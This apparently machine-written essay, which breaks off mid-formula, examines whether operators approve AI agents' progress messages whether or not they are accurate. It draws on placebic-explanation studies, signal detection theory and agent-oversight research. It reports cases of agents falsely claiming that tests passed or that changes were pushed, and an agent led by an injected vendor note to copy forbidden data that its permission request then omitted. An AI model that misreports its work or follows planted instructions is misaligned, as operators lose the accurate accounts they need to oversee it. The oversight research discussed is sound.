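# Do AI agents' progress messages win operators' approval whether or not they are accurate?

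## What agents tell operators, and what it would mean for accuracy not to matter

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a file editor. For example, a developer might describe a bug to a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which then reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and reports back. The person who supervises the work is the operator, or the reviewer when judging a single item. An operator can approve what the agent has done or proposes to do, reject it, or stop the agent. Few operators follow every step, so they rely largely on what the agent writes about its work when deciding. It therefore matters whether they approve because the text is accurate or merely because the agent provided some text and it reads well.

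An account is any text an agent writes about its own work, whether a plan beforehand, a progress message during the work, or a completion report afterwards. Products often mix accounts with other material. For example, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a computer-use agent whose screen listed its steps with summaries in between. Some agents also pause to show a permission prompt, a request for the operator to allow one specific action before it runs.

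The software around the agent keeps an action log, a record of each tool call the agent made. The agent does not write this log, so an operator can use it to check the agent's account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' accounts with their logs for several thousand real coding sessions. In one completion report, an agent claimed "All tests pass," but no test program had run. Its log held twelve actions, each a file read or a text search through the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but its log contained a status check and no push.

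The report in the first case contains a false claim even if the tests would have passed, because the agent had no test result to report. A claim counts as false here if the log or the resulting state contradicts it or does not support it. Claims about outcomes need more evidence than claims about actions. A log can confirm that an agent edited a file, but "the bug is fixed" also requires an action that verified the fix. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 disputed claims into misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated task success and faulty technical explanations. It includes only claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded, so it describes the false claims people catch and gives no rate for the ones they miss.

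An omission is an action the agent took that its account does not mention. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that real reports referred to only about one action in eleven. An omission matters if the missing action would have changed the operator's decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Partway through, an instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request describes the recipient, the tool and the file name accurately, but it does not mention the copied rows, so an operator could approve sending data the user had ruled out without having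 been told anything false.

A progress message can be fluent without being accurate. A reader can judge from the text alone whether it is clear, confident and well organised, but checking its accuracy requires comparing it with the work. A language model can write "all tests pass" just as smoothly when it has run no tests as when it has run forty. Common measures of text quality assess fluency, not accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that model-written explanations of forecasts score between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility, and that all three are properties of the text.

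### Presence, content and two theses

Suppose reviewers judge one faulty action under four conditions. Some see no message, some an uninformative message, some an accurate one and some an inaccurate one. Write A(none), A(empty), A(true) and A(false) for the share who approve in each case. The presence effect is the change that an uninformative message produces compared with silence:

presence effect = A(empty) − A(none)

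The content effect is the change that a message's assertions produce compared with an uninformative message:

content effect = A(true) − A(empty) for a true account, and A(false) − A(empty) for a false one

"Working on the changes you asked for" is an example of an uninformative message, since whoever assigned the task already knows that. Psychologists use the term "placebic explanation" for a related case, text that has the form of a reason but adds no information. The idea goes back to experiments that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they proposed that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied by an empty one.

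Without the uninformative message as a comparison, a study cannot separate the effect of receiving any message from the effect of what the message claims. If operators approve a faulty action 40% of the time when the agent is silent and 55% of the time when it reports "all tests pass", the 15-point increase could come from the presence of a message, the reassuring claim in it, or both.

The claim that accuracy does not matter can take a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, reviewers approve a faulty action equally often whether the account of it is true or false, so A(true) = A(false). A true account of a faulty action discloses the fault, so the strong form implies that people who read "three tests still fail" approve as readily as people who read "all tests pass". This is hard to believe when the admission is that blunt. It is easier to believe when the true and false accounts differ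 in one line halfway down a long report, or when the reader needs some expertise to see that the disclosed fact is a fault.

The weak thesis is that a fluent account makes reviewers somewhat more likely to approve faulty actions than no account would. This can be true even if reviewers pay close attention to content. Someone who reads "all tests pass", believes it and approves the work has responded to the message's content, and would presumably have rejected the work after reading that three tests failed. Evidence that false reports lead reviewers to approve faulty work therefore supports the weak thesis but not the strong one.

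Despite the names, the strong thesis does not imply the weak one either. If operators approve nearly everything out of habit, true and false accounts will win approval equally often, so the strong thesis holds. But operators will approve just as often when the agent reports nothing, so the weak thesis fails.

### Why believing a false message can be reasonable

It is tempting to treat every approval of faulty work as a lapse by the reviewer. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in, shows why this is too quick. Suppose that 90% of an agent's actions are correct, and that the agent sends a success message after 95% of its correct actions and after 60% of its faulty ones. The probability that an action is correct, given a success message, is then

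P(correct | success message) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.855 / 0.915 ≈ 0.93

The message raises the probability that the work is correct from 90% to about 93%. The gain is small because the agent also often sends the message after faulty work. If the agent sends it after every action, the message is equally common after correct and faulty work, so the probability stays at 90% however well written the message is.

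In this example, the absence of a success message is much more informative than its presence. The agent sends no success message after 5% of correct actions and 40% of faulty ones, so its absence lowers the chance that the action was correct to 0.045 / 0.085, or about 53%.

Whether a success message, or its absence, should change a reviewer's decision depends on the stakes. Suppose approving a correct action is worth 1, approving a faulty one is worth −k, and rejecting either is worth 0. Before knowing whether the agent will report success, a reviewer should approve whenever k is below 9, since correct actions outnumber faulty ones nine to one. The limit rises to about 14 after a success message and drops to about 1.1 when the expected message doesn't appear. If k = 5, approving everything yields an average of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 per action, while approving only on a success message yields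 0.855 − 0.30 = 0.555. Decision theorists call the difference, here 0.155, the value of information, meaning the improvement in expected results that a signal allows an ideal reasoner. It is zero for a message that the agent always sends. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) builds its method for evaluating explanations on this quantity.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and its prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, and that it can help only people who would otherwise fail to extract what the inputs contain. The same should hold for a summary computed from an action log. An operator with unlimited time and skill would find it redundant, and it can help a real operator only by saving effort or drawing attention to the right line of the log.

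A reviewer who follows the policy above will be wrong in about 7% of approvals, and those errors need not be due to carelessness. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which counts acceptance as appropriate only if the AI turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which counts it as appropriate if there was good reason to expect the AI to do better than the person alone. If a person has historically been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it then errs. A single approval of a faulty action therefore cannot show that a reviewer was indifferent to accuracy, which can only be shown with approval rates over many actions, both good and faulty.

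### Discrimination and readiness to approve

Hossain and colleagues use two such rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of faulty or forbidden actions that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of correct and permitted actions they approve. The researchers report the two together because a screen can lower the unsafe approval rate by making reviewers reject everything.

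Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, offers a way to combine the two rates. It assumes that each action leaves the reviewer with some impression of soundness, stronger on average for good actions than for faulty ones but with a good deal of overlap, and that the reviewer approves whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Two things can then differ between one reviewer and another, or between one approval screen and another: how far apart the two sets of impressions lie, and where the threshold sits. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. With z standing for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve (so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64), they come out for approvals as

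d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

c = −½ × [z(legitimate approval rate) + z(unsafe approval rate)]

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is how well a reviewer can tell good actions from bad. It is zero for a reviewer who cannot tell them apart and grows as the reviewer gets better. The criterion c measures how ready the reviewer is to approve. It is zero when the reviewer leans neither way and negative when the reviewer leans towards approval.

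An invented example shows what the formulas are for. Suppose reviewers work first in silence and then with a running narration from the agent.

| Condition (invented figures) | Good actions approved | Faulty actions approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Narration | 95% | 55% | 1.52 | −0.89 |

Narration has made these reviewers more willing to approve actions, but it hasn't changed their ability to tell good actions from bad. The share of correct decisions would have hidden this, because it depends on how many actions are faulty, even when the reviewers behave the same way. If half the actions are faulty, the share falls from 75% to 70% with narration, which looks harmful. If one in ten is faulty, the share rises from 87% to 90%, and narration looks helpful.

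A shift in c is not bad in itself, because the best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work, and describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. If 90% of actions are correct, the example's threshold when the agent is silent suits an operator for whom approving a faulty action does about four times as much harm as approving a correct one does good. The threshold when the agent narrates suits a ratio of a little over two. So the narration has led reviewers to act as if bad approvals had become little more than half as harmful, though nothing about the work has changed.

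Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that researchers can test this with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no decisions. The formulas also fail when a rate reaches 0 or 100%, which could happen if operators approve nearly everything. One common fix is to add half an approval to each count, and one to each number of trials, before computing the rates.

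Changing what an approval screen shows can shift both d′ and c. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers judged requests on one of four approval screens. Those who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the next action, approved 91.7% of legitimate requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones. Those who saw the user's original restriction and a full chronological log approved 87.5% and 32.5%. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.26 for the prompt and 1.60 for the log, and a c of −0.75 and −0.35. Reviewers with the log told the requests apart better and were less inclined to approve them, which is roughly what one would hope for from added evidence. In the invented example, narration has neither effect.

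Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection as a framework for human oversight of AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to ten datasets in which people accepted or refused an AI's recommendation on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. The people in these studies leaned towards refusal. When their first answer conflicted with the AI's, they adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases. This may not carry over to agents, since an operator reading a completion report seldom has a first answer to defend. Where the AI also explained its advice, Berger and colleagues saw no clear pattern in how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice, or in how readily they accepted it.

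Other work has found similar results for explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations affected people's willingness to follow correct and incorrect advice to a measurably similar degree, so there is no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between losses from relying too much or too little and losses from poor discrimination between cases. Its reanalysis of an earlier experiment found that explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

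### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the two theses directly by pairing each of the four message conditions with both good and faulty actions and recording whether reviewers approve. The eight cells might look like this for an agent that has worked on a date-handling bug.

| Message | Good action (all tests pass) | Faulty action (three tests fail) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no text | no text |
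| Uninformative | "Working on the date bug." | "Working on the date bug." |
| Accurate | "Date bug fixed. All tests pass." | "Date bug not fixed. Three tests fail." |
| Inaccurate | "Date bug not fixed. Three tests fail." | "Date bug fixed. All tests pass." |

The rival views of approval predict different rates in the right-hand column. If a message wins approval just by being present, approval of the faulty action should rise from the first row to the second and then stay level. If reviewers respond to the message's content, approval should drop in the third row and rise in the fourth. If approval is mostly habit, all four rates should be about the same.

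Comparing the columns shows whether reviewers respond to accuracy. The message "Date bug fixed. All tests pass." appears in both columns, but it is true in one and false in the other. Reviewers who rely only on the text will approve equally often in those two cells, however closely they read it. Only reviewers who check the message against something else will approve less often when it is false. A reviewer can therefore be highly sensitive to a message's content but quite insensitive to its accuracy, and an experiment that left out the good actions would miss this.

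Reviewers in every condition should have the same access to the code changes and the log, or else the conditions will differ in evidence as well as in message text. The accurate and inaccurate messages should match in length and confidence. Reviewers who usually get messages may take a missing one as bad news and reject the work with good reason, since in the Bayes example a missing success message was strong evidence of a fault. A group that never receives messages would avoid this problem.

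The strong thesis also predicts a difference of zero, which is hard to establish because a small study that finds no significant difference is only weak evidence that none exists. Hossain and colleagues had 120 unsafe decisions on each screen, and their 95% interval for the difference between their two richest screens ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. An interval that wide could not confirm that true and false accounts do equally well. Experimenters testing the thesis would have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, perhaps five points, and recruit enough people to measure it.

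A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that crosses all these conditions. The evidence on whether accuracy matters to approval is therefore indirect, from studies that vary one part of the design and hold another fixed. Hossain and colleagues crossed their four screens with legitimate and unsafe requests but did not vary whether the agent's message was true. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. They manipulated the quality of the work and the outward signs of failure rather than the agent's account of it.

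Other studies vary the truth or quality of a text but don't measure whether people approve an agent's action. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes two experiments in which people classified birds or architectural styles with AI support. Deliberately wrong explanations made performance worse in both. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), AI advice about health claims shifted people's beliefs as much with a bad explanation as with none. Better explanations shifted beliefs more, but the quality of the explanation mattered much less than getting advice at all. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a study of belief in misinformation, suggests that a false explanation may even persuade better than an honest one.

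Lukassen and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of an explanation's presence from the effect of its content. In their study, language models standing in for human readers judged energy forecasts with and without an explanatory text. The explanations raised the judges' confidence but not their accuracy, and a placebic control showed that the rise in confidence came from the presence of text rather than what it said. Because the judges were not human, the result is at most a hint about how operators would respond.

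## The case that a message wins approval by being there

Agents differ widely in how much they report while they work. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor ran almost silently until it had finished, the general-purpose agent Manus narrated every step, and the search assistant Perplexity previewed its steps but withheld intermediate results. If a message wins approval by being there, operators of an agent that narrates every step will approve more faulty work than operators of a nearly silent one, even if both agents make the same mistakes.

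Progress messages might win approval in three ways, whether or not they are accurate. Operators may agree with something phrased as a reason before they weigh it. They may value a result more when the message shows effort, and a long, fluent message may make them more confident. One completion report often combines all three: "I reviewed the fourteen files that handle dates, corrected the parser because it was causing the error, and confirmed the fix." The sentence contains a "because", a count of files and no hesitation, and an agent could write it unchanged after a failed repair.

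### An empty reason at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that the form of a reason alone wins agreement comes from a university library in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people about to use the copying machine and ask to go first. Some heard only the request: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and the rest heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the favour as small if the person approached had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer.

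| Share who agreed (number of people asked) | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (15) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) |
| Large favour | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) |

For a small favour, an empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points, and a real reason added 1 more. For a large favour, an empty reason had no effect, and a real one raised compliance by about 18 points. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They proposed that people follow a script for small requests, roughly "favour plus reason, so comply", in which any reason will do, but have a motive to consider the reason itself when complying takes effort.

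These groups are very small. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated that the 33-point gap has a standard error of 14 points, which makes it a little over twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 for the same comparison. This is the probability of a gap at least this extreme if the empty reason made no difference. The original paper reported a significant result because it compared people who heard no reason with everyone who heard either kind. When all sizes of favour are combined, agreement rises from 37.5% with no reason to 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one, which would suggest that a reason's presence and its content matter about equally.

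The estimate of zero for large favours is no more certain. With 25 people in each group, the data are compatible with an empty reason raising or lowering agreement by as much as 24 points. Gelman also estimated that the presence effect differed between small and large favours by 33 points, with a standard error of 19. The size of the favour was not fully random either, because it depended partly on how many pages people had brought with them. The study is therefore weak evidence both that empty reasons work and that they stop working when more is at stake.

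Langer and colleagues also ran two less-cited experiments with written messages, which resemble completion reports more closely. They expected readers to comply with a pointless message if its form was familiar. In one experiment, they mailed a meaningless questionnaire to New York physicians and to people picked from the telephone directory. Physicians returned it 55% of the time when the cover letter had a form the researchers thought was usual, and 32% of the time otherwise. People from the directory returned it less often with the supposedly usual form (20%) than without it (37%). Afterwards, the researchers said they had guessed the usual form correctly only for people like themselves.

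For the other experiment they collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to see what a typical memo looked like, rather than guessing. Most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only content was an instruction to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who got it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got it in some other form. That difference is significant only on a one-sided test. A secretary who returned the memo may also have thought about it, since returning it takes almost no effort and somebody may want it.

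Still, the idea is easy to apply to agents' messages. An operator who has read two hundred completion reports knows what one looks like, and might approve the next because it has the usual headings and line about tests. Langer and colleagues allowed that their subjects might have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters considered relevant, and did not believe that people who respond this way have blank minds.

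### Later attempts to repeat the result

If people comply automatically when they hear "because", a bad reason should work as well as an empty one. Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested this at copying machines by varying the kind of reason. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was within the experimenter's control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"). In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, controllable reasons also did worse than the requests from the 1978 experiment, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. In a fourth study, Folkes instructed 69 undergraduates to think about the requests, and took the resulting pattern of compliance as further evidence that people process what they hear.

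Folkes's results count against the simple form of the script, because people who respond only to the presence of a reason cannot prefer one reason to another. The results are still consistent with a narrower version, in which people reject a reason that sounds wrong but accept one that gives no information. People could reject "I don't want to wait" because it tells them something unflattering about the speaker. Langer and colleagues replied in 1985 that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman observes that this is a much weaker claim than the one most readers have taken from the 1978 paper, that meaningless explanations do as well as meaningful ones.

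In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) reviewed replications of the original study and knew of only one published direct replication. In that study, by Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer (2009), an empty reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations over no reason, and a real one by 0.69, which is close to the original small-favour pattern. But Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants, and exclusions on that scale can change a result. Looser replications produced smaller effects, mostly between 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. In one of these, the effect was slightly larger for large requests than for small ones, the opposite of what the script theory predicts.

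Heino and colleagues also ran their own trial, in which they sent a text message each morning to 280 Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week. Half got a plain reminder and half got one that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The two groups wore the sensor for almost the same time, a median of 4,909 minutes with the plain reminder and 4,808 with the reason. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. Heino and colleagues concluded that there was reason to consider this line of work "a degenerating research programme", a term from the philosophy of science for a theory that its supporters defend mainly by adding exceptions.

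The Finnish trial resembles an agent's progress messages more closely than the photocopier study does in that its messages were written, routine and repeated. But the students had already agreed to wear the sensor, so there was no decision left for the reason to influence, whereas an operator who receives a completion report still has to decide whether to approve the work. Some students also may not have opened the messages.

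### Is an approval a small favour or a large one?

Even if the 1978 pattern is real and empty reasons lose their power once a request is large, it doesn't follow that operators who approve a renamed variable without careful reading will read carefully before an agent deletes a database. By a large request, Langer and colleagues meant one that takes more effort to comply with, not one that might do more harm. The two went together at the photocopier, because anyone who let a stranger with twenty pages go first had to stand there and wait.

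On an approval screen, a request can be easy to grant and still have serious consequences. Clicking "approve" takes the same second whether the action affects a variable or a database. Any harm from a bad approval comes later and may fall on someone else. Rejecting takes more effort, because the operator has to find out what is wrong and tell the agent what to do instead. If people attend to a reason only when a request takes immediate effort to grant, then even a dangerous approval is a small favour, and an empty message could win it.

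If expected harm is enough to make people pay attention, operators are more likely to do so, but only for actions they recognise as harmful. They often learn what an action involves from the agent's own description. Hossain and colleagues constructed a request to send an auditor a file into which the agent had copied forbidden invoice rows, and it looked like a small favour. The photocopier data cannot show which reading is right, because effort and expected harm rose together in that study.

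A more basic difference is that a person at a photocopier is deciding whether to do a favour, and neither answer is incorrect, while an operator is judging whether work is sound. The agent's account is supposed to be evidence for that judgement. "Because I have to make copies" may also legitimately help the request as a courtesy, by showing that the stranger feels an explanation is due. Experiments with machines are needed to find out whether empty text affects judgements of a machine's output.

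### Empty explanations from software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues adapted the design of the photocopier study to a diet app. In their laboratory, 30 people with a background in IT each used the app to plan meals for a fictional mother, a nurse who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch the app recommended a salad, with two alternatives. Ten people used a version with no explanations, ten a version with empty ones ("We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm") and ten a version that described how the app calculated calories and nutrients and how certain it was. The app was a mock-up that gave everyone the same recommendations.

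Two of the ten people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Six of those who saw real explanations agreed strongly, compared with three of those who saw empty ones. On most of the other questions about trust, the median answer was the same for empty and real explanations and a point lower for no explanation. People also rated the scope and content of the empty explanations about as adequate as those of the real ones.

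The choice of lunch is the closest measure of approval here, because accepting the recommendation meant overriding the mother's stated preference. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of ten people given empty explanations and four of ten given real ones. The difference between 0 and 4 out of 10 could plausibly be due to chance (two-sided Fisher p ≈ 0.09). The tie between the two explanation groups is even weaker evidence that an explanation's content doesn't matter, because a real difference of 40 percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of ten.

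The supposedly empty explanation also contained a claim about the outcome. The text next to the salad promised users "the best result" if they took the recommended meal, and gave only the empty reason that the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they had wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three who turned it down said they knew the app promised a better result with it. These people had read the text and understood the claim. By the definitions used here, at least part of what looks like a presence effect was a content effect, produced by an unsupported claim. An agent that writes "this is the best approach, based on my analysis" is making the same kind of claim.

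Ooge, Kato and Verbert used a cleaner placebo in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*. They gave 37 students aged 13 to 18 a website, Wiski, that recommended mathematics exercises. After each of five exercises, one group saw why the site had picked the next ones, with an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how their peers had done. A placebo group read only that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining students saw only the recommendation.

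The results were almost the reverse of what one might expect from the diet app. The empty explanation did not raise trust on the questionnaire. The placebo group's answers did not differ significantly from those of the group with no explanation, and its median scores for the site's competence and integrity were the lowest of any group. Several students noticed that they had been told nothing. Yet the placebo group accepted more recommendations than the group with no explanation. A student picked at random from the placebo group had about a 73% chance of having accepted more than a student picked from the group with none. The p-value was 0.039 on a one-sided test, or about 0.08 on a two-sided one.

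Ooge and colleagues suggest an explanation. Students who didn't want a recommended exercise could go back to the full list, where each exercise was labelled easy, average or hard. Those who were shown no reason for the recommendation may have gone to the list for the information in the labels. If so, the empty sentence left fewer students feeling that they needed to look elsewhere, without persuading anyone that the recommendation was good. For an operator, looking elsewhere means opening the action log or the changed files. An agent's message could then increase unsafe approvals without increasing trust, by making the screen look complete.

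The photocopier, diet app and mathematics site comparisons all lean towards a presence effect on behaviour, each with a two-sided p of 0.08 or 0.09. Several small results in one direction deserve more weight than a single one, although results that lean this way are also easier to publish. All three comparisons concern low-stakes decisions about a short wait, a pretend lunch or a practice exercise. Even explanations with real content do not always change what people accept. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who used a prototype to plan nurses' shifts said they valued its explanations and spent time looking at them. But they did not accept significantly more of its advice than without explanations, and were no more confident in their decisions. In some other studies, empty or poor explanations backfired.

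### Visible effort

Unlike the explanations above, progress messages mostly describe work, such as "Searching the repository", "Reading the configuration" or "Running the build". They may win approval because they make effort visible. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton called this the labor illusion in a 2011 paper of that name, which reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. On the travel site, people searched for flights. Some got their results at once, some waited with only a progress bar, and others waited while the site listed the airlines it was searching. The site offered all of them the same flights.

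People normally value a service less the longer they wait for it, but Buell and Norton found that people sometimes preferred a slower site that showed its work to one that returned identical results instantly. They argue that people who see the work believe the service has made more effort for them, so they feel reciprocity towards it and value it more. The effect depended on the outcome, however, and showing effort on the dating site did not make up for a poor match.

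That limit should reassure operators less than it seems to. People on a dating site can see that a match is poor. An operator often cannot see that a code change is faulty, or can see it only after checking, and so may approve the change without seeing the bad outcome that would cancel the effect. On the other hand, Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, and someone can be grateful for hard work and still think the result is wrong.

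Operators also have some reason to take effort as a sign of quality, because among human workers care and time usually go with better results. The same holds for an agent only if it takes more steps when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that is stuck on a bug may well read more files and run more commands than one that finds the cause immediately, in which case a long list of steps is, if anything, a bad sign. An accurate list can therefore still mislead an operator who reads it as evidence of success.

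The study by Kirmayr and colleagues comes closest to testing an agent's progress messages. They sat 45 people in a mock-up of a car with a voice assistant that carried out requests such as finding a contact's address in an email, planning a route there and adding a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant worked without further comment and then gave a full answer. The other announced steps and results about every five seconds as it worked, and ended with a short summary. Each person used both versions, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane. Tasks lasted either 26 or 45 seconds, and both versions took the same time.

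People still felt that the version with updates was faster, by about one standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. On the same scale, their rating of the overall experience rose by 0.54 and their trust by 0.38, while the mental load they reported fell by 0.26. Kirmayr and colleagues had predicted that more interruptions would increase the load. In interviews, people said they would like detailed updates from a new assistant, fewer as it proved reliable, and detailed ones again for unfamiliar or high-stakes requests.

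So an agent's running commentary can raise trust in it, at least after four short tasks. But the study does not show that the mere presence of the commentary was responsible, because the "silent" version also displayed a message. It acknowledged each request with a click and the on-screen words "I am planning...", which are uninformative, much like "Working on the changes you asked for". The study therefore compared a nearly empty message with a series of informative ones, which makes it closer to a test of content and timing than of presence. The researchers considered adding a version with only minimal cues such as "working on it", which would have helped to separate these effects, but left it out because the design was already large and earlier work had shown that such cues make waiting feel shorter.

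The study also had no version with false updates. The assistant's messages followed a fixed script in which every step succeeded, and the experimenters told participants that the study was about how the assistant gave feedback, not how well it performed. Trust that rises when an assistant truthfully reports good work may be appropriate. The study did not measure approval decisions either. Its four outcomes were perceived speed, task load, user experience and trust, all measured by questionnaire. The assistant started navigation without asking, so participants had no chance to accept or reject any route, correct or not.

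### Length and fluency

A longer account might also persuade just by being longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people recruited online questions that a language model had answered, along with the model's explanation of each answer, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Many of the questions came from a test on which people without specialist training score little better than chance, so most participants could judge the answer only by the explanation. Many operators are in the same position when an agent reports on code they did not write.

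People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and how confidently they were worded, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate, and did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If reviewers approve whenever they feel sure enough, longer reports would shift the criterion without improving d′, as narration did in the invented example earlier.

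This is better evidence for the presence view than the photocopier experiment in one respect, since the participants were judging whether a machine was right. But everyone saw some explanation, so the experiment compares longer explanations with shorter ones, not with none. Longer explanations also usually contain more assertions, and a reader may reasonably find a claim more credible when it comes with supporting detail. The size of the overestimate probably won't carry over to current agents. The models were early (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and the researchers had picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. A reader who assumes that an AI system is usually right will overestimate the accuracy of such answers whatever the explanation looks like.

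Long messages may win approval partly by discouraging scrutiny. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that people who get long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic. The obvious reason is that checking takes time. Checking a two-line report against the log might take a minute, while checking forty lines might take half an hour, and the operator can see this before starting. A long report may therefore get less checking than a short one, even though it contains more that could be false.

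The same experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also shows that people respond to the wording of an explanation as well as its length. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that explanations of low-confidence answers began by admitting doubt, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the admission of doubt came at the start of the explanation, where it was hard to miss. An operator may not read far enough to see a skipped test mentioned in the ninth bullet point of an agent's report.

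## The case that reviewers respond to what a message says

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, admissions of doubt helped readers. This fits the idea that operators are short of time rather than gullible, and that they read what the agent wrote, trust it about as much as the agent's record warrants, and check it when that takes little effort. If so, an empty message should not make approval more likely, and a bad one should make it less likely than no message would. A false message should win approval only as long as exposing it takes too much effort.

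This view can explain much of the evidence that explanations persuade people just by being present. The diet app's supposedly empty explanation made a claim, and in the photocopier study an empty reason didn't make people more likely to agree once the favour was large. The view still has to explain why people so often accept wrong answers that come with explanations they could have checked.

### The cost of checking

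Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an answer. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and they argue that it is a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who gets an AI system's answer can accept it as it stands or engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the answer.
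2. Accepting takes almost no effort but gives a wrong result whenever the AI is wrong. Engaging takes effort but can catch the error.
3. People weigh these costs and benefits, not necessarily consciously, and tend to do whatever seems the better value.
4. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance if it makes checking much cheaper, and does little if checking it is about as much work as doing the task.

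Many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because checking those explanations took nearly as much work as doing the task itself. For instance, checking a written argument about a reading-comprehension question means reading the passage.

The earlier example of approval stakes, in which approving a faulty action costs k times what approving a correct one gains, allows a rough version of this trade-off in numbers. Take an operator who would otherwise approve, and a check that never leads to the rejection of good work. Checking is worthwhile if

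c < q × d × k

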